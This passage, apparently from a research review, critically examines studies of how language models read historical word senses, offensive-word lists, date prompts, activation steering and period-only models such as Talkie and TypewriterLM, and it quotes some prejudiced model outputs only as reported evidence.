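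They then gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the definitions of each word, without the word itself or any dates, and asked whether at least one definition was offensive and at least one was not. They were concerned that a model given the word would judge it by its associations in recent text and by what the model had been safety-trained to avoid, instead of by the definitions. This step reduced the list to 522.

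Withholding the word is a sensible precaution, but the paper does not show that it was necessary, because it reports no run with the word included. When the researchers added solved examples and quotations to a prompt that withheld the word, the model kept 2,427 words instead of 522, so its answers still depended heavily on the prompt. Withholding a word also does not always conceal it, since one definition of *snowflake* begins "A crystal of snow".

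Franzese and colleagues state that models tend to treat words that are purely offensive today as if they had always been offensive. They cite only a 2025 paper by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser for this, which, judging by its title, compares instruction-tuned models with models trained on human feedback as abuse detectors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) summarises research on the same comparison, in which instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 tended to flag too little abuse and models trained on human feedback, such as LLaMA-2, often flagged too much.

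A model that calls a word's harmless past use offensive may be projecting a modern sense backwards, or it may flag too much in general, with old and new words alike. A test for projection would have to ask the model how offensive the word was in a particular period and check the answer against dated examples.

The next step in building HALTT comes closer to such a test. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models judged whether each of the 522 words was offensive, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. A word counted as changed if a model labelled it offensive in only one role. The models' answers differed between the roles, so they could to some extent avoid applying modern senses when given a date.

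However, the answers from two runs of the same model had only about 20 percent of their words in common, and those from different models about 5 percent. The prompt for the historical role also gave away part of the answer, since it stated that *snowflake* and *retarded*, which are both on the final list, were not offensive.

The researchers combined ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found and removed four by hand. They report that all 19 remaining words went from neutral to derogatory. They attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers rarely printed insults while most of the modern posts come from extremist forums. In at least one case, this hides an older derogatory use. *Swine* is on the list, but in Shakespeare an enemy of Richard III already calls him a "foul swine".

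Franzese and colleagues suggest using the list to measure how often detectors flag harmless uses, such as *curry* in a recipe. Researchers could run that check on both old and new sentences to separate the effect of an ambiguous word from the effect of the text's age, a question Chronoberg leaves open. *Faggot* is one of the 19 words, so the test could include the firewood example.

### What counts as amplifying a stereotype

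Chronoberg also warns in its introduction that misreadings may amplify outdated stereotypes. Hegde and colleagues cite only one work there, a general survey of how language-technology research deals with bias. Their own experiment cannot test the claim, because a detector produces a label or a score rather than text that could contain a stereotype.

Suppose a model summarises an old novel. If it took *faggots* for a slur, it would misread the text and accuse the author of a prejudice that is not there. If the novel is racist and the summary repeats its views as fact, the model is passing on a prejudice from its source. Amplification requires a summary that is more racist than the novel:

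amplification = B(output) − B(source)

where B is a measure of prejudice that researchers apply in the same way to both texts. The source can be a single passage or everything the model learned from. A misreading could move the result in either direction, since a model that missed a forgotten insult would make the novel seem milder than it was.

### Stereotypes in novels from different decades

Models can pick up stereotypes from books. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned three models, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral, separately on each decade's novels. They had each version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and used GPT-4 to sort the answers by social group.

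Llama 3 made the CEO a woman in 4 of 50 answers (8 percent) after training on novels from the 1950s, and in 11 of 50 (22 percent) after training on novels from the 2010s. This fits the idea that older books carry older stereotypes, but the samples are small, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Other results went the opposite way. When a sentence asked who had defaced a monument, the share of answers that named Muslims rose, though not steadily, from 22 percent for the 1950s to 48 percent for the 2010s. The share of answers in which a mathematician was Black fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. A model trained only on recent novels could therefore have stereotypes that one trained on older novels lacked.

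The researchers attribute these patterns more to the books than to the models, because different models gave similar answers after the same training. All three models described nurses as women in 69 to 73 percent of answers. Their answers varied much more for the top student in a physics class, where the share of women ranged from 15 percent for Mixtral to 47 percent for Gemini. What the models had learned before fine-tuning probably still affected their answers.

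The main comparison is between models trained on different decades, so it does not measure amplification, which would require comparing a model with its books. The researchers could not have made that comparison for CEOs in the 1950s data, because they found no CEOs in their novels from that decade. The model's answers about CEOs must have come from its earlier training or from what the novels implied about other jobs. For nurses or murderers, they could count the characters in the books and check whether the model exaggerated the pattern.

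### The prejudices of a model trained on old text

Talkie, a language model trained only on text published before 1931, shows that a model can express outdated prejudice without giving words modern senses. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked whether Talkie would let a Black professor teach the user's child. The reply was no, and it added that Black and white people should be "kept separate". Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men. Neither answer depends on a word that has changed its meaning. Training on old text may be a good remedy for conflating modern and historical senses, but it can also introduce the prejudices of the period.

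Polay and colleagues blame the choice of training text. Talkie was trained on printed works in English, most of them probably by elite white men, and apparently on no handwritten sources. Five months before the release, Farr asked two of Talkie's developers what they would leave out of the training data and how they would acknowledge the gaps. According to the article, they considered such questions outside the project's scope.

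The developers have said that adding guardrails in post-training would skew the model's answers. The critics reply that the developers had already done this when they selected the training texts. After the release, the developers added a filter that hides answers it flags as potentially inappropriate behind a "Show it anyway" button. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer represents, at best, a narrow perspective on the past.

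Their explanation is plausible and agrees with Poibeau's argument that historical models reflect the surviving archives, but the article does not test it. The article quotes a few selected answers without estimating how often Talkie gives such answers, and does not compare them with the training text, which the developers had not released. The quoted answers are evidence that Talkie can produce prejudiced text, but not that its answers are more prejudiced than its sources.

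A chatbot could exaggerate the prejudice in its sources even if it understood every word correctly. Suppose 60 percent of the old passages about segregated schools support them and 40 percent oppose them. A model that answered in those proportions would support segregation 60 percent of the time, but one that always gave the most likely answer would support it every time. This may be part of what Polay and colleagues mean when they complain that Talkie speaks "in the voice of its narrowest slice".

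None of these studies isolates amplification caused by changed word meanings. An experiment could do so by having a model summarise old passages that contain a word like *faggots*, along with copies in which an editor has replaced the word with an unambiguous phrase such as *bundles of sticks*. If the summaries of the originals were more prejudiced than both the passages themselves and the summaries of the copies, the ambiguous word would be the likely cause. If both sets of summaries were equally prejudiced, the prejudice would have to come from somewhere else.

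## Experiments that supply a model with the date

When an old sentence has no date, a language model has to work out the period from the wording. If models give old words their modern senses because they fail at this step, telling them the date should reduce the errors. In principle, this is easy to test by changing only the date.

In the earlier worked example, adding a date should raise the probability of the old sense from about 0.05 to 0.9 in a model that had learned the sense well, but only from about 0.03 to 0.3 in one that had learned it poorly. Both probabilities rise at least tenfold, so an improvement after adding a date does not prove that the missing date was the only problem.

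A false date is a useful control. Labelling a sentence from 1900 as written in 2020 should push the model towards the modern sense. If the false label helps as much as the true one, the improvement must come from something other than the date.

Researchers have put dates into prompts and training text, and have shifted a model's internal calculations towards a chosen period. None of the experiments below checked whether, in a particular sentence, a model gave the correct sense to a word whose meaning has changed, so they test the claim about conflation only indirectly.

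### A date in the prompt

*How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) measured how well a small model predicted old text with and without a label stating its period. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B without post-training. The Italian test set had 732 sentences from five books printed between 1610 and 1689, and the Russian one had 374 sentences from 1752 to 1801. Levchenko paired each old sentence with a modernised version. GPT-5-mini wrote the modernised Italian sentences, and a person checked them. Sentences from an 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I Promessi Sposi*, which was very likely in the model's training data, served as an easy comparison.

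| Text | Extra tokens in the old version | Perplexity, old ÷ modern | Similarity of old and modern embeddings | Change in perplexity with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, 1610–1689 | 27.5% | 2.42 | 0.85–0.94 | −58% |
| Russian, 1752–1801 | 25–36% | 1.25 | 0.91–0.98 | −17% |
| Manzoni, 1840–42 | about 0% | 1.70 | 0.92–0.99 | not reported |

Old spelling breaks words into more tokens. In the Italian books, about 79 percent of the increase in tokens came from the long s, an old form of the letter that looks similar to an f. Extra tokens make a text take more computation to process, but they did not reliably predict how surprising it was. Age also explained little of the difference among the Italian books. An academic preface from 1687 had a perplexity ratio of 3.22, while a set of historical portraits from 1689 had a ratio of 1.81.

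The label for the Italian sentences was "Il seguente è un testo italiano del XVII secolo" ("The following is an Italian text from the seventeenth century"). Nine words cannot teach a model the vocabulary of a period, so if the date caused the large fall in perplexity, the model must already have learned a good deal of seventeenth-century Italian that it did not use without the label.

But the label also names the language and adds some Italian before the sentence. Short sentences are hard to predict partly because the model has no context at the start, and one 31-character fragment had a perplexity of about 2,700. Almost any introduction in Italian might have lowered the perplexity. Levchenko reports no test with a label that named only the language or gave the wrong century, so the date's share of the 58 percent is unknown. With the label, the old Russian also had a lower perplexity than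 its modernised version, but the modernised sentences apparently had no label.

Old spelling seems to help a model recognise the period. In another of Levchenko's tests, replacing every long s in the 1687 preface with an ordinary s, while keeping the old vocabulary, raised the perplexity from 174.8 to 194.0. Levchenko suggests that the old letters had prepared the model for old words. This agrees with the probability argument, in which spelling is a cue to the date.

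However, perplexity is an average per token, and the new spelling reduces the number of tokens, which Levchenko's figures imply fell from about 5,290 to 4,370. Multiplying each count by the logarithm of the perplexity gives a rough total for how surprising the whole text was, and this total falls from about 27,300 to 23,000. The text as a whole therefore probably became easier to predict, and the average may have risen only because the respelling removed many easily guessed word fragments. Averaging per token also affects the ratios in the table, which probably understate how much harder the old Italian and Russian were.

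### Why better prediction is not the same as correct reading

A date label can lower perplexity without changing how a model reads any word whose meaning has shifted. The label may lead the model to expect old spellings and words such as *eziandio* ("also"), which modern Italian hardly uses and which has no common modern sense to cause confusion. Words with a misleading modern sense may make up a small part of a text, so a model could misread all of them and still predict the rest much better with the label.

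The similarity scores have a related weakness. They compare the embedding of a whole old sentence with that of its modernised version, and random pairs scored between 0.22 and 0.35. Levchenko concludes from the high scores that models can be "highly capable readers" of the past, even when they predict old text badly. That conclusion is reasonable for searching documents by subject, which usually depends on the general content of a passage.

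Similar embeddings for an old sentence and its modernised version do not show that the models interpret each word correctly. Misreading one word may hardly change the embedding of a long sentence. The modernised version may also keep a word whose meaning has changed. If an editor updated only the spelling of "The conversation at supper was verie gay", the two versions would have nearly the same embedding even if the model took both to be about homosexuality. A more informative test would compare the old sentence with two paraphrases, one for each sense of *gay*, and see which was closer.

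A model may fail to use what it has learned even when the prompt gives the correct date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* reported that GPT-4o still wrote modern prose when given the year and a sample of period writing, although Underwood and colleagues later found that the newest models largely avoid this.

### Dates in the training text

Passages in an ordinary model's training text rarely come with a reliable date, so the model may have had little chance to learn what a date implies about the words that follow. In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022) addressed this by training BERT further on passages that each began with a time token, a special token that stood for the passage's year or period. They called the resulting model TempoBERT.

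The time token let BERT use the date as well as the surrounding words to predict a hidden word. The researchers also hid the time token in some passages, so that the model had to predict the date from the text, a technique they called time masking. TempoBERT could then fill a gap with a word suited to a given date, or estimate a sentence's date. The paper's example is *awful*, whose meaning moved from "marvelous" to "disgusting" over two centuries.

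Time masking made TempoBERT much better at dating text. Given single sentences from *The New York Times* of 1981–2020, the model trained with masking chose the right decade out of four 52.7 percent of the time. When the researchers included the time tokens but never hid them, accuracy was 32.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so adding dates to the training text was not enough for this task. Even with time masking, the model was wrong almost half the time, which shows that a sentence may contain little evidence of its date. Telling 1850 from 2000 should be easier than telling neighbouring decades apart.

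Rosin and colleagues also used TempoBERT to rank words by how much their meanings had changed. One of their scores was

score(w) = average of |p₁(s) − p₂(s)| over sentences s containing w

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a sentence comes from the earlier or the later of two periods. A word scores highly if the sentences that contain it are easy to date. This worked well on a Liverpool football forum, where the two periods were only a few years apart. It worked less well across two centuries, probably because nineteenth-century style gives away the date of a sentence whether or not the word in question has changed. Comparing the word's average embedding in each period gave better results there.

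In Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, the date enters the model's calculations directly instead of appearing as an extra token. Attention is the step that determines how much each word contributes to the representation of every other word. In the standard form,

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers calculated from the words, and d is the number of columns in Q and K. The softmax function turns the scores in the brackets into weights that add up to 1. Temporal attention adds a table T, calculated from the date:

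temporal attention = softmax(Q (TᵀT / ‖T‖) Kᵀ / √d) V

Here ‖T‖ is the overall size of T, and dividing by it keeps the scores from becoming too large. The date can now change every weight, so in principle the word *supper* could affect the representation of *gay* more in a text from 1790 than in one from 2020.

The researchers compared temporal attention and time tokens with human rankings of how much words had changed, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For German, temporal attention scored 0.763 and time tokens 0.582. For English, the scores were 0.520 and 0.467, but the test had only 37 words. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.520 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.72, so chance could easily explain the difference. These rankings also do not test how a model reads a particular sentence.

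Boros (2026), in *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether the year of publication helps a model find the names of people, places and organisations in historical French and German documents, a task with a right answer for each passage. Boros took a model already trained on historical text and added the year in five ways, each with two methods of representing it, which made ten versions. Most were not significantly better than the model without dates. One had a p-value of 0.041, but with ten independent tests there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one result below 0.05 by luck.

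This result gives little support to the idea that dates help. It may not apply to word senses, because a model can often recognise a name from its form and position. The model may also have inferred the period from the old spelling and scanning errors, in which case the year would have added little.

### TLM-1: learning words and dates together

TLM-1, the model that answered Obama whatever year it was given, uses time tokens on a broader range of text. Duderstadt and Helm began with Ettin, an existing model with 400 million parameters, and added one token for each year from 1990 to 2019. They trained it to predict both words and dates by minimising a combined error:

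L = 0.5 × L_date + L_content

The researchers hid the year in 90 percent of passages. They also hid about 20 percent of the words, in runs of up to four tokens. L_date is the error in predicting the hidden years, and L_content is the error in predicting the hidden words. The finished model correctly predicted 70 percent of the hidden years and 54 percent of the hidden words.

These settings may also explain the Obama answers. Because the year was usually hidden, TLM-1 got much more training in inferring the date from words than in using the date to predict words. Duderstadt and Helm suspect such a trade-off but did not vary how often they hid the year to test it.

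Their Bayesian queries rely on the task that the model was trained on more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TLM-1 gives 1995 a probability of 0.09 when *Clinton* fills the gap in the sentence about the president, and 0.03 when the gap is empty. The name makes 1995 three times as likely. If each of four candidate names starts with a probability of 0.25, Clinton's probability for 1995 becomes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the filled sentence with the empty one also corrects for any hint of a date in the other words.

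The method gives all candidates equal starting probabilities, which discards the model's own estimate of how well each one fits the sentence, so it needs a list of sensible candidates. It could in principle be used for word senses, with paraphrases instead of names. A researcher could replace *gay* with *merry*, *cheeky* or *homosexual* and see which version the model dated closest to the original text. Duderstadt and Helm did not try this, and TLM-1's range of years would be too short for the gold-expedition line.

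They tested semantic change by a different route. For each word, they collected sentences from every period, hid the word and recorded what TLM-1 put in its place. In the early 1990s the substitutes for *cell* included *tissue*, *bone* and *cage*. By the 2000s they included *flip*, *camera* and *smart*, all of which go with *phone*. For period i and substitute j, the researchers calculated

M_ij = average of P(f_j | d) over the sentences d from period i

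where P(f_j | d) is the probability of substitute f_j in sentence d. They treated these averages as a network linking periods to substitutes, and measured its modularity, which is high when a network splits clearly into separate groups. A word whose early and late substitutes differ should have high modularity.

The test compared 50 words that, according to dictionaries, had gained senses with the number words from *one* to *twenty*, whose meanings are very stable. The 95 percent confidence interval for median modularity was 0.181 to 0.232 for the changed words and 0.010 to 0.027 for the number words, so the method clearly separated the two groups.

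Number words are an unusually easy comparison, however, because the natural substitutes for *seven* are other numbers in any year, while those for an ordinary noun may change when people write about different things. Duderstadt and Helm assume that a change in substitutes shows a change in meaning. The study of *schizophrenia* described earlier gives a reason to doubt this, because that word spread to new contexts while the proportions of its senses stayed the same. The list of changed words also includes *mouse* in the sense of a computer device, although people were using computer mice well before 1990.

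The date may also have contributed little to these results. In a sentence about someone's cell phone bill, the other words suggest *phone*-related substitutes whether or not the model is given the year. Duderstadt and Helm report no comparison with an undated model trained on the same text, so the test cannot show how much TLM-1 gained from its time tokens.

### Period information inside ordinary models

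TLM-1 learned the order of the years. Its 30 time tokens started with identical embeddings, but after training they lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order (Kendall's tau of 0.98, where 1 means the orders match exactly). TLM-1 was given explicit dates, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary models also represent time periods.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, contain clues to the text's period. For *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) ran four existing models on parliamentary and political texts from 1803 to 2026. Without changing the models, they trained a separate network to break the activations into simpler features. One feature responded most to the formula "asked the Minister whether" and peaked in 1900–1945. Another responded to "Does he not agree that" and peaked in 1980–2004.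 These examples concern turns of phrase, and even the features the researchers classed as semantic relate to such things as negation and quantity, not to the older and newer senses of a word. The study therefore does not show that the models use clues to period to interpret words.

Ordinary models also seem to assume a current year by default. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses of 13 models to estimate which year each treated as current. On average, the estimate was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. This fits the idea that models tend to treat undated text as recent, although the year a model treats as current may differ from the year it would assign to a quotation.

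### Shifting a model towards another period

If a model represents period internally, researchers may be able to change that representation without mentioning a date. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Time Travel Engine* on four open models in English and Chinese. Each model answered the same 15 prompts, such as how to treat a fever, first in the role of someone from an earlier era and then in a modern role. The difference between the average activations in the two roles gave a direction for that era. The fullest version of the method also used activations from real historical texts and fitted a smooth curve through the eras.

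While a model processed a new prompt, the researchers added the direction to its activations:

h′ = h + λ × |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the model's original activation, v is the direction for the era and λ sets the strength of the shift, usually between 5 and 15 percent of the size of h. One model's answer to a question about how to live a good life, after a shift towards Early Modern English, began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". The shift also lowered perplexity on real texts the researchers had set aside, and the drop was generally largest when the direction matched the text's era.

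To test knowledge, An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, then counted how many items came from after the target era. With the fullest method, an average of 26 percent of the items from the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B came from after that era, and 61 percent came from the era or before. These figures should add up to 100 percent under the paper's definitions. They may fall short because some answers contained nothing the researchers could date. The results also varied widely, and the simplest method worked better for Llama and Gemma. The results tables compare the shifting methods only with one another, so they do not show whether any of them works better than simply asking the model to answer as someone from the period.

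A model might avoid later inventions only because it is imitating old prose. To separate knowledge from style, the researchers collected sentences with the same meaning in the styles of different eras. "Time waits for no one", for example, became "Time and Tide wait for no Man, but ever flow onward." They found the main directions in which the activations for these versions differed, and removed that part from the direction for the era:

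v_knowledge = v − (the part of v that lies along the style directions)

In a separate set of tests, the share of items from after the target era in the base Qwen model was 19 percent before the researchers removed style and 17 percent after. The effect on knowledge therefore did not depend entirely on the removed style. In Gemma, however, the share rose from 28 to 36 percent with the same method. Removing style also increased errors for the oldest era. An and colleagues conclude that complete separation of style from knowledge "remains elusive".

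The directions probably also encode information other than time period. In one published example, adding the Old English direction to an English request for a poem about a winter storm produced a poem in Chinese.

The choice of eras is a greater limitation for word meanings. The "Modern" era for English runs from 1700 to the present, so none of the directions could distinguish what *gay* meant in 1790 or 1900 from what it means today. The study tested style and knowledge of the period, but not whether a shift changed the sense a model gave to a word.

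### Unrecognised periods and unlearned senses

A date contains no information about what a word once meant, so if adding one improves a model's answers, the model must already have learned something about the period. The fall in perplexity that Levchenko reported is evidence of such learning for old Italian vocabulary and spelling, provided that the date caused at least part of the fall. An and colleagues' results are similar evidence for facts about the past, because they shifted their models by changing activations, without any further training. Both results suggest that a model can learn about a period and still fail to identify it or use what it learned.

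With TempoBERT and temporal attention, it is harder to tell whether the original problem was not knowing old senses or not recognising the period. The models were trained on historical text as well as dates, so they may have improved at either or both.

None of these experiments shows that a model never learned an old sense. A model can have both the date and the relevant knowledge and still answer wrongly, as TLM-1 did when asked about presidents. Evidence of a missing sense would be stronger if a model given the correct date kept choosing the modern sense across several forms of the question and when asked to choose between paraphrases.

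## Experiments that train models on separate periods

To test whether recent training text causes misreadings, researchers have to change the text and train again, because giving a date to a finished model doesn't show what it would have learned from other text. One approach is to train a model on text in date order. Another is to build a period-only model, which is trained from scratch on text from before a chosen date or within a chosen span.

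### Training in date order

Hegde and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on Chronoberg, their collection of dated books. In the main experiment, a model learned from the books of 1750–1799, then from those of 1800–1849, and so on until 2000. The researchers tested it on two sets of sentences from each 50-year interval, one with words whose valence score had stayed the same over time and one with words whose score had shifted.

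A model trained on one body of text and then another often gets worse at the first, because the new training changes parameters that the model learned from the old text. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. By the end of training, the model's perplexity on sentences from 1750–1799 had risen by 13 percent for stable words and 34 percent for shifting words. In the caption to these results, Hegde and colleagues write that the model forgot more on the stable words, but their numbers and main text show the reverse.

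They also tried two methods that are meant to reduce forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the error that training tries to minimise:

total error = error on new text + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is one of the model's internal numbers and θ*_i is its value after training on the earlier text. F_i estimates how much the model's predictions for the earlier text depend on that number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more those predictions depend on a number, the larger the penalty for changing it.

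Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the existing numbers alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

W is a table of the model's existing numbers, and training adjusts only the two narrow tables A and B. The researchers set their width, r, to 8 and the scaling factor, α, to 16. If W had 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, A and B together would hold 32,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in W.

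Plain training in date order raised perplexity on the earliest sentences by 13 percent for stable words and 34 percent for shifting words. Elastic weight consolidation cut the rise for stable words to 6 percent but helped less with shifting words. LoRA did slightly worse than plain training for stable words, with a rise of 15 percent, but better for shifting words, with a rise of 23 percent. A summary table in the paper exaggerates LoRA's advantage by comparing 15 percent with 34, figures that match the results for different sets of sentences.

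Neither elastic weight consolidation nor LoRA can prepare a model for text it has not yet processed. Perplexity on later intervals rose by an average of 33 percent with plain training, 29 percent with elastic weight consolidation and 27 percent with LoRA.

Hegde and colleagues suggest that shifting words are hard to retain because later text contradicts what the model learned about them earlier. That is plausible, but word frequency could also explain the result. Several of the words with the largest shifts in valence, such as *bewitchments* and *heartbreak*, are uncommon, so sparse data may have caused some of the shifts. A model may also forget uncommon words faster whether or not their meanings have changed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare stable and shifting words of equal frequency.

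The last stage of training is also unusual. Project Gutenberg has few books from after the 1920s, and training was set to run for 30 passes through the text. Repeating a small, unrepresentative set of books that many times could cause a lot of forgetting even if the language had hardly changed.

A larger limitation is that the experiment shows forgetting but does not directly test web-style training. Developers of web-trained models normally mix text from different periods, so a Victorian novel may appear at any point in training, between two recent web pages. Hegde and colleagues trained models on the intervals in order and on single intervals, but not on all the periods shuffled together.

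Researchers could train a shuffled model on the same books, without dates, and test it on the same sentences. If it predicted shifting words as well as the single-interval models did, mixing the periods would not have harmed prediction. If it did worse on shifting words but not on stable ones, that would support the claim about undated text, although perplexity would not show which sense the model had given a word.

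### Adapting a modern model or starting afresh

Researchers who want a model of older English can fine-tune a modern model on old text or train a new one from scratch. MacBERTh, which did best on Early Modern English in the gap-filling test described earlier, is an early example of the second approach. Its developers pretrained it only on English text from 1450 to 1950.

MacBERTh was trained without web text, but its training data mixed writing from five centuries, so the model still has to infer the date of an undated sentence.

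In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided Project Gutenberg books into five shorter periods: 1750–1820, 1820–1850, 1850–1880, 1880–1910 and 1910–1940. Each period had 10 million tokens for training and another 5 million for testing. Few of the books had reliable dates, so the researchers used a language model to estimate them from the author and title.

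For each slice, they trained a model with 345 million parameters from scratch. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Because 10 million tokens is very little text, they trained the small models in two steps. They first trained two "teacher" models on the slice, then trained a "student" of the same size on both the text and the teachers' predictions. This took about four and a half hours per slice on one graphics processor, compared with about eight hours for fine-tuning Llama.

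Each small model had its lowest perplexity on text from its own period, and its perplexity rose steadily on older and newer text. The fine-tuned models had low perplexity on text from every period. Those tuned on the earliest slices performed clearly better on text from their own period, but this advantage was much smaller for those tuned on later slices.

The small models, however, had weaker general ability. When tested on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, they were right 70 to 74 percent of the time, while unmodified Llama 3 scored 82 percent and the fine-tuned versions scored up to 84 percent. The models trained on later slices did better, perhaps partly because the test sentences are in modern English.

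To see whether the models knew senses from after their period, the researchers used example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which gives the year of the earliest recorded use of each sense. They removed the last word of a sentence and checked whether it was among the model's 100 most likely completions. They then calculated

leakage = share of later senses completed correctly

corrected leakage = leakage / share of earlier senses completed correctly

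The correction matters because a stronger model completes more sentences of every kind and can sometimes predict a later sense from the context. Even after the correction, the fine-tuned models leaked more than the small ones.

One sentence is about a car that the police keep towing to a car *pound*, a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750–1820 ranked *pound* first, but the word was not among the top 100 predictions of the model trained from scratch on the same text. The fine-tuned model must have kept this sense from its original training, because the 1750–1820 text could not have contained it.

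Other cases are less clear. In a sentence about an athlete who won "three gold and a *silver*", the small model for 1750–1820 ranked *silver* about thirteenth, although the dictionary dates this use to 1960. The model probably predicted it from the word *gold*. The same model ranked *line* fourteenth in a sentence ending "the end of the line", a figurative use dated to 1948. The exact phrase is not in its training text, but Fittschen and colleagues suggest that older uses, such as a family line that ends, made the word predictable.

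Adapting a modern model therefore does not make it forget modern senses. The sentence about the towed car is modern, so *pound* is the right answer and this leakage is not conflation. Conflation would be giving *pound* a modern sense in an old sentence, which the test did not check. Training from scratch makes sense for anyone who wants a model with no knowledge of the future, but a model that knows both senses and can tell which one applies might be better for understanding an old book.

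The comparison also can't separate the effect of modern pretraining from that of model size, because Llama 3 8B has more than 20 times as many parameters as the small models. Fittschen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model pretrained on modern text, which would have been a closer match, but set it aside because it performed worse than both of the others.

They also used the small models to study how particular words changed. In a sentence about a conversation "in the station at fort wayne", *station* was much more predictable for models trained on text from after the spread of the railways. Across many sentences, the railway sense became more predictable suddenly, in the 1820–1850 slice, while the older sense of a camp or stopping place became more predictable gradually. This suggests that models trained on separate periods can pick up a new sense at about the right time.

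Their account of *cholera* is less convincing. The test sentence is about sick pigs and uses the word in a sense first recorded in 1837. The model for 1750–1820 ranked the word about thirteenth, while the model for 1910–1940 did not have it in its top 100. The researchers link this to the word's narrowing from a range of stomach complaints to one human disease. But the word was also missing from the top 100 of the model for 1820–1850, when writers began to use it for the pig disease. The rankings may be mostly noise, since they come from one sentence and models trained on so little text.

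### The larger models of 2026

In 2026 several teams trained period-only models on far more text. *A Language Model from 1913* presents TypewriterLM, and Levine and colleagues released Talkie. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur trained three smaller models on Polish text. In September 2026 Yakura and colleagues still counted Talkie among the largest period-only models.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Period |
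|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost 98% from books in Harvard's libraries | 1700–1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions | Before 1931 |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, mostly from newspapers and magazines | 1800–1918 |

These models are useful for testing the claim about web text only if their training text ends when it is supposed to. Most of the dates come from library catalogues, and even a correct catalogue date can be misleading.

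### How later text gets in

TypewriterLM's developers excluded works with a catalogue date after 1913, but the catalogue date for a journal or yearbook may be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter, including one that describes the new republic of Czecho-Slovakia. As a result, TypewriterLM could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. An earlier version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The developers traced that leak to the journal of the US House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789.

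Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic runs of words, and removed the documents it flagged from Talkie's training text. Some later text still got through. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws, and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues suggest that the later text probably came from modern documents with the wrong date, or from introductions and footnotes added to old books.

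Kocur describes the most thorough filtering of the three. Before training, Kocur searched the Polish text for words such as *hitler* and *gestapo*, for publishers' marks such as ISBNs, and for phrases containing later years. Many of the matches were not anachronisms. *Stalin* was a surname in the press of 1914, and a newspaper of 1908 mentioned a loan that would run until 1968. An encyclopedia seemed to refer to 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. Kocur therefore accepted weaker evidence of a later date only alongside other signs, such as a spelling that became standard after 1918.

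The search removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5 percent of the collection, including all 331 that contained *hitler*. After training, Kocur checked the literary works again and found 90 that were certainly too late. Eleven of them were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. These 90 documents make up 0.04 percent of the corpus. If every work by an author or translator who lived past 1918 were also too late, the figure would be 0.38 percent.

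TypewriterLM's developers measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. Under the looser of their two standards, an answer was correct if it included at least one accurate detail that the question had not given. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training met this standard for 20.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.6 percent of later ones. Talkie's figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent.

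A model may leak little simply because it knows little about any period. The correction that Fittschen and colleagues used for this gives 0.6 / 20.3, or about 0.03, for TypewriterLM and 0.9 / 53.3, or about 0.02, for Talkie. Talkie gave more answers about events after its cutoff but leaked slightly less relative to what it knew. Both results rest on fewer than ten leaked answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

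Leaks on this scale probably matter little for word meanings. In the earlier worked example, a very small share of old text had almost no influence on how a model read an undated sentence, and the same reasoning applies to a very small share of modern text in an old corpus. Leaks matter much more when researchers test whether a model can predict later events, because a single document may contain the answer.

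### What the models show about word meanings

TypewriterLM's developers asked the model to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a *train* as a body of cars drawn by a locomotive, a nineteenth-century sense. It defined *coach* as a horse-drawn vehicle and *matches* as "the act of matching or adjusting any thing in competition," with no mention of lighting a fire.

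The developers call this a preliminary exploration and conclude that the model can produce senses from different parts of its period. The questions contained no date and no sentence from a book, so they did not test whether the model would choose the right sense while reading. Some of the answers also avoid modern senses but would be poor definitions in any century. TypewriterLM defined a *wheel* as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive", although its training text must have often mentioned carts and carriages.

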